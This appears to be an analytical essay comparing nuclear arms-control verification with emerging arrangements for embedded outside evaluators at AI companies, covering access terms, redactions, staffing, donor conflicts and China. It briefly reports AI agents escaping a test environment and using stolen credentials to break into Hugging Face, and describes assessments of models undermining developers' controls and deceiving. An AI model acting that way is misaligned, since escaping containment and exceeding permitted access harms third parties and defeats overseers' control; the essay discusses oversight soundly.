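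In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, held a two-day workshop on arms control and AI for about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The number of checks and the depth of inspectors' access counted most toward the score. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 58.7, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Agreements on the more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than the rest.

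Wan and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict checks because each wanted them and could demand them of the other. The 2015 Iran agreement doesn't fit this well, since it ranked fourth, with a score of 48.8, although inspectors went only to Iran. The scores also depend on the weights the team chose, and they measure what an agreement provides for, not how much cheating it would catch.

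For AI, the team expects governments to borrow the lighter tools, such as regular reports and inspections triggered by particular events. It thinks deep access to AI systems and training data would be much harder to arrange and justify. Within months, American companies were giving some access of that kind to outside organisations, but they had chosen those organisations themselves, which is different from admitting a foreign inspector.

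### A commercial and general-purpose technology

Companies develop AI to sell it, and they fear losing secrets to rivals as well as to foreign governments. This makes the chemical and biological weapons treaties a closer precedent than the nuclear treaties. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors arrive on 12 hours' notice, and the country being inspected cannot refuse them. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological convention partly because it might expose companies' trade secrets. Commercial secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle, but governments have overcome it when they wanted a treaty enough.

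The many uses of AI chips are a harder problem. Uranium enrichment also has peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring the share of uranium-235. No single measurement separates a dangerous AI model from a harmless one. The same chips can train either, and a finished model can help a chemist or a poisoner. The Princeton group's method of finding one number that a political argument depends on will work for some questions about AI, such as how many chips a country has or where they are. It is less useful for deciding which models are dangerous.

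### Evidence inside the companies

The nuclear outsiders could learn a great deal without permission. Reactor physics is in textbooks, seismic waves from nuclear tests cross borders, and the US government publishes its budgets. Outsiders can study parts of AI in the same way, by counting data centres in satellite images, tracking chip sales or testing models that companies have released. But they cannot see how a company trains a model or what the model does before its release.

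Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these hidden stages matter most. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says the incident arose much earlier in development than the stage when outsiders usually test a model. It adds that the risk depends partly on how the company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot judge by testing the finished product. Apollo was itself seeking access inside AI companies, so it had a stake in the argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

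In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then did the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had begun work on these terms. The six METR staff have company equipment, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

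By then, METR had completed most of an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

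Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing. It could therefore disclose more than Sidney Drell, who could not even say what advice he had given President Nixon. But experts corrected Schlesinger's death toll by examining the Pentagon's assumptions, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can examine all of the evidence here.

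Redactions have mattered less on other subjects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR reported that, apart from some exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies may find it easier to let outsiders describe a model's bad behaviour than to reveal what makes their research fast.

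METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report's argument about the danger of models automating AI research, and expected the company to update the public version. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access could hardly have made that criticism with authority.

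### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced narrower agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations will examine different parts of its work.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
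| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, details the terms of the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about such models, so the public will learn least about the models that outsiders cannot test. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

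Apollo's staff also cannot publish what they learn from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

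Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI answers that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, and says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

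The Soviet authorities gave the American seismologists in Kazakhstan similar access, but switched off their instruments before each nuclear test. The Americans could still report when the stations were off. Transluce has kept a similar right and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. The seismologists also had data from stations outside the Soviet Union, which the Soviet authorities could not switch off. AI assessors need sources of evidence outside a company's control, such as tests of released models or meters that someone else owns, so that the company cannot end all scrutiny by withdrawing its permission.

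### Competing with AI companies for staff

The weapons laboratories had far more money than the Princeton group, but many of the group's recruits had been activists and would not have wanted to design warheads. An AI company, however, can offer a well-paid job on its safety team to an engineer who worries about AI, so independent groups cannot count on moral objections to keep their staff.

Specialists have also moved more freely between the companies and the outside groups. Amodo dates the field of AI verification to a 2020 paper whose contributors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and think tanks. Miles Brundage helped write that paper while he was at OpenAI, and later worked on both of the main plans for a complete verification system. People like him know what a company could hide and which checks its engineers would find unworkable. The Princeton group benefited in the same way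 from von Hippel's time at Argonne.

It is unclear how many verification specialists have left for AI companies or chipmakers, or how much more they earn there. Nuclear postdocs earn modest pay, so the gap could be large. Coefficient Giving has offered to match experienced people's salaries, which suggests that funders see pay as an obstacle to recruiting them.

A company can also try to buy the whole organisation, whereas Livermore could hire a promising physicist away from Princeton but could not buy the Union of Concerned Scientists. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in *The Information* that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire apparently thought it could be worth more by staying independent. The price OpenAI considered equals more than a century of nuclear security philanthropy at the $47 million a year that Toma estimated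 in 2022.

Employees who stay at a company can help outsiders, at some risk to themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. The researchers fear that the dismissals will discourage others from speaking openly. If that happens, assessors who depend on interviews would learn less.

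The case for permanent university posts, which MacArthur tried to create, is therefore stronger in AI than it was in arms control. A university cannot match a company's pay either, but it can offer security and the freedom to publish. Universities could also share specialists with engineering firms, since verification needs expensive hardware. Von Hippel described how physics departments did not count policy analysis as physics. That obstacle may be smaller in AI, because designing a secure chip is ordinary computer science or electrical engineering. An engineer who also wants to work on treaties would still need a department that values both kinds of work.

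### Donors with a stake in AI

MacArthur's money came originally from insurance and Carnegie's from steel, so neither foundation stood to lose much if Congress cancelled a missile. But many current and expected donors to AI safety hold shares in AI companies, and those shares could lose value if verification led to strict limits on AI development.

The conflict could also work in the other direction, since a donor whose wealth depends on one company might prefer rules that burden its competitors, or an agreement that slows China while American companies carry on. A research group could adopt such preferences without being told to, by proposing the projects its funder is most likely to support. These possibilities are reasons for caution, but they don't show that any donor has changed a finding.

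The OpenAI Foundation has the most complicated position. It may soon be a large donor to AI safety, and Transluce can appeal to its board's safety committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and having such an appeal is better than having none. But if the foundation also became a major funder of outside assessors, they would depend on it both for income and for settling their disputes with the company.

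METR and Transluce have tried to limit their dependence by refusing payment for this work, although both use computing that the companies provide. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers sell model use. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

A critic who writes as SE Gyges thinks these safeguards are far from adequate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify many METR staff under the rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

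The second point, about legal authority, is stronger. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that friendships have not silenced it, but METR lacks a bank examiner's legal authority. Princeton had no legal power over the Pentagon either, but it could manage without it because it rarely needed the Pentagon's permission to work. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

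The nuclear groups always had some such conflicts too. The agency that makes American warheads helped to pay for the paper on Iran's Arak reactor, but critics could still check the calculations. Having several funders with different interests also offers some protection, as it did for the Princeton group in its first years. Foundations whose wealth has little to do with AI could therefore help verification groups even if they gave much less than Coefficient, although most large endowments now probably own some technology shares.

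### Counterparts in China

Evgeny Velikhov could get foreign seismologists into Kazakhstan because he advised Gorbachev and was willing to take a risk on them. No comparable figure has emerged in AI verification. Participants in the Berkeley workshop that Cankaya described found essentially no community in mainland China working on treaty verification, so American specialists have nobody in particular to work with.

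That finding comes from a meeting of about 40 people in California, who might not know about work inside the Chinese government or army. Chinese chip designers and cryptographers also have many of the necessary skills, whether or not they think of themselves as working on treaties. But a secret project would not give outsiders a partner to work with. Velikhov was useful partly because outsiders knew who he was and could telephone him.

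China and the United States have had some contact at a more general level. Both were among the countries that signed the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, agreeing that many risks from AI need international cooperation. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues saw early signs that Chinese leaders recognised global security risks from AI, but thought it too soon to tell how China would respond to proposals for an agreement. Such statements make a joint experiment easier to propose, but it would still need a laboratory, a budget and an official who can approve visas.

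The scores from the Uppsala workshop give a reason to start with an AI agreement between two countries. Three of the four agreements with the strongest verification were between Washington and Moscow, and Wan and colleagues found that agreements among many countries tend to have weaker checks even when the weapons are equally dangerous. The United States and China both have advanced AI companies, and each would want to inspect the other's. But they are less evenly matched in chips, and checks built into Nvidia's hardware would leave China relying on an American supplier.

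In the nuclear case, personal contact came well before agreement. Von Hippel went to Moscow in 1983, three years before the seismologists, and small groups of Chinese physicists attended the early summer schools on arms control. A similar school for AI verification would cost little and could start before either government had decided on a treaty. Chinese institutions would have to be free to send people, however, and this may be much harder for Chinese engineers now than it was for Soviet scientists in the late 1980s, when Gorbachev's glasnost made such contact easier.

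### Keeping up with the technology

The Princeton group could study plutonium for decades because its physical properties do not change. The formula for enrichment work that von Hippel and Glaser used in 2014 would have given the same answer in 1974, and the decoy problem that Garwin and Bethe described in 1968 was still a problem for missile defence in 2025. By contrast, an AI specialist who spends two years testing a security feature may find that the newest chips no longer have it.

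METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025, measured on the company's version of a standard index of AI capabilities, has been 1.9 times as fast as before. If that rate continued, a two-year grant would cover nearly four years of progress at the old pace. The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny.

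Assessments of AI models are already arriving late. METR's November review covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. The same delay would not have made a study of Soviet missiles less useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent, and that repeating a test may require a model's weights. If both the model and the test change between two assessments, nobody can tell which change caused a different result.

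Arms control treaties have had to adapt as well, though more slowly. Wasil and colleagues give the examples of hypersonic missiles under New START and advances in genetic engineering under the Biological Weapons Convention. They recommend putting technical experts inside the bodies that run AI agreements. The International Panel on Fissile Materials is a model for experts outside government. AI policy needs such a standing group even more than nuclear policy did, because estimates about AI go out of date sooner.

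The pace of change in AI also affects which methods are worth developing. Light will travel through optical fibre no faster in ten years, so the time a chip takes to reply will still show the farthest away it could be. Power meters will still measure electricity use, although the patterns that reveal training may change. Specialists can build lasting expertise in these physical measurements, as the Princeton group did with reactors and centrifuges, but they will have to update their knowledge of particular chips and models far more often.

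Analysts of AI need funding that does not fix their subject in advance. Von Hippel could drop a line of work when his annual report no longer convinced him, and an analyst of AI may need to do so every few months. The access agreements are even shorter than the grants. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI, and Apollo has four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.
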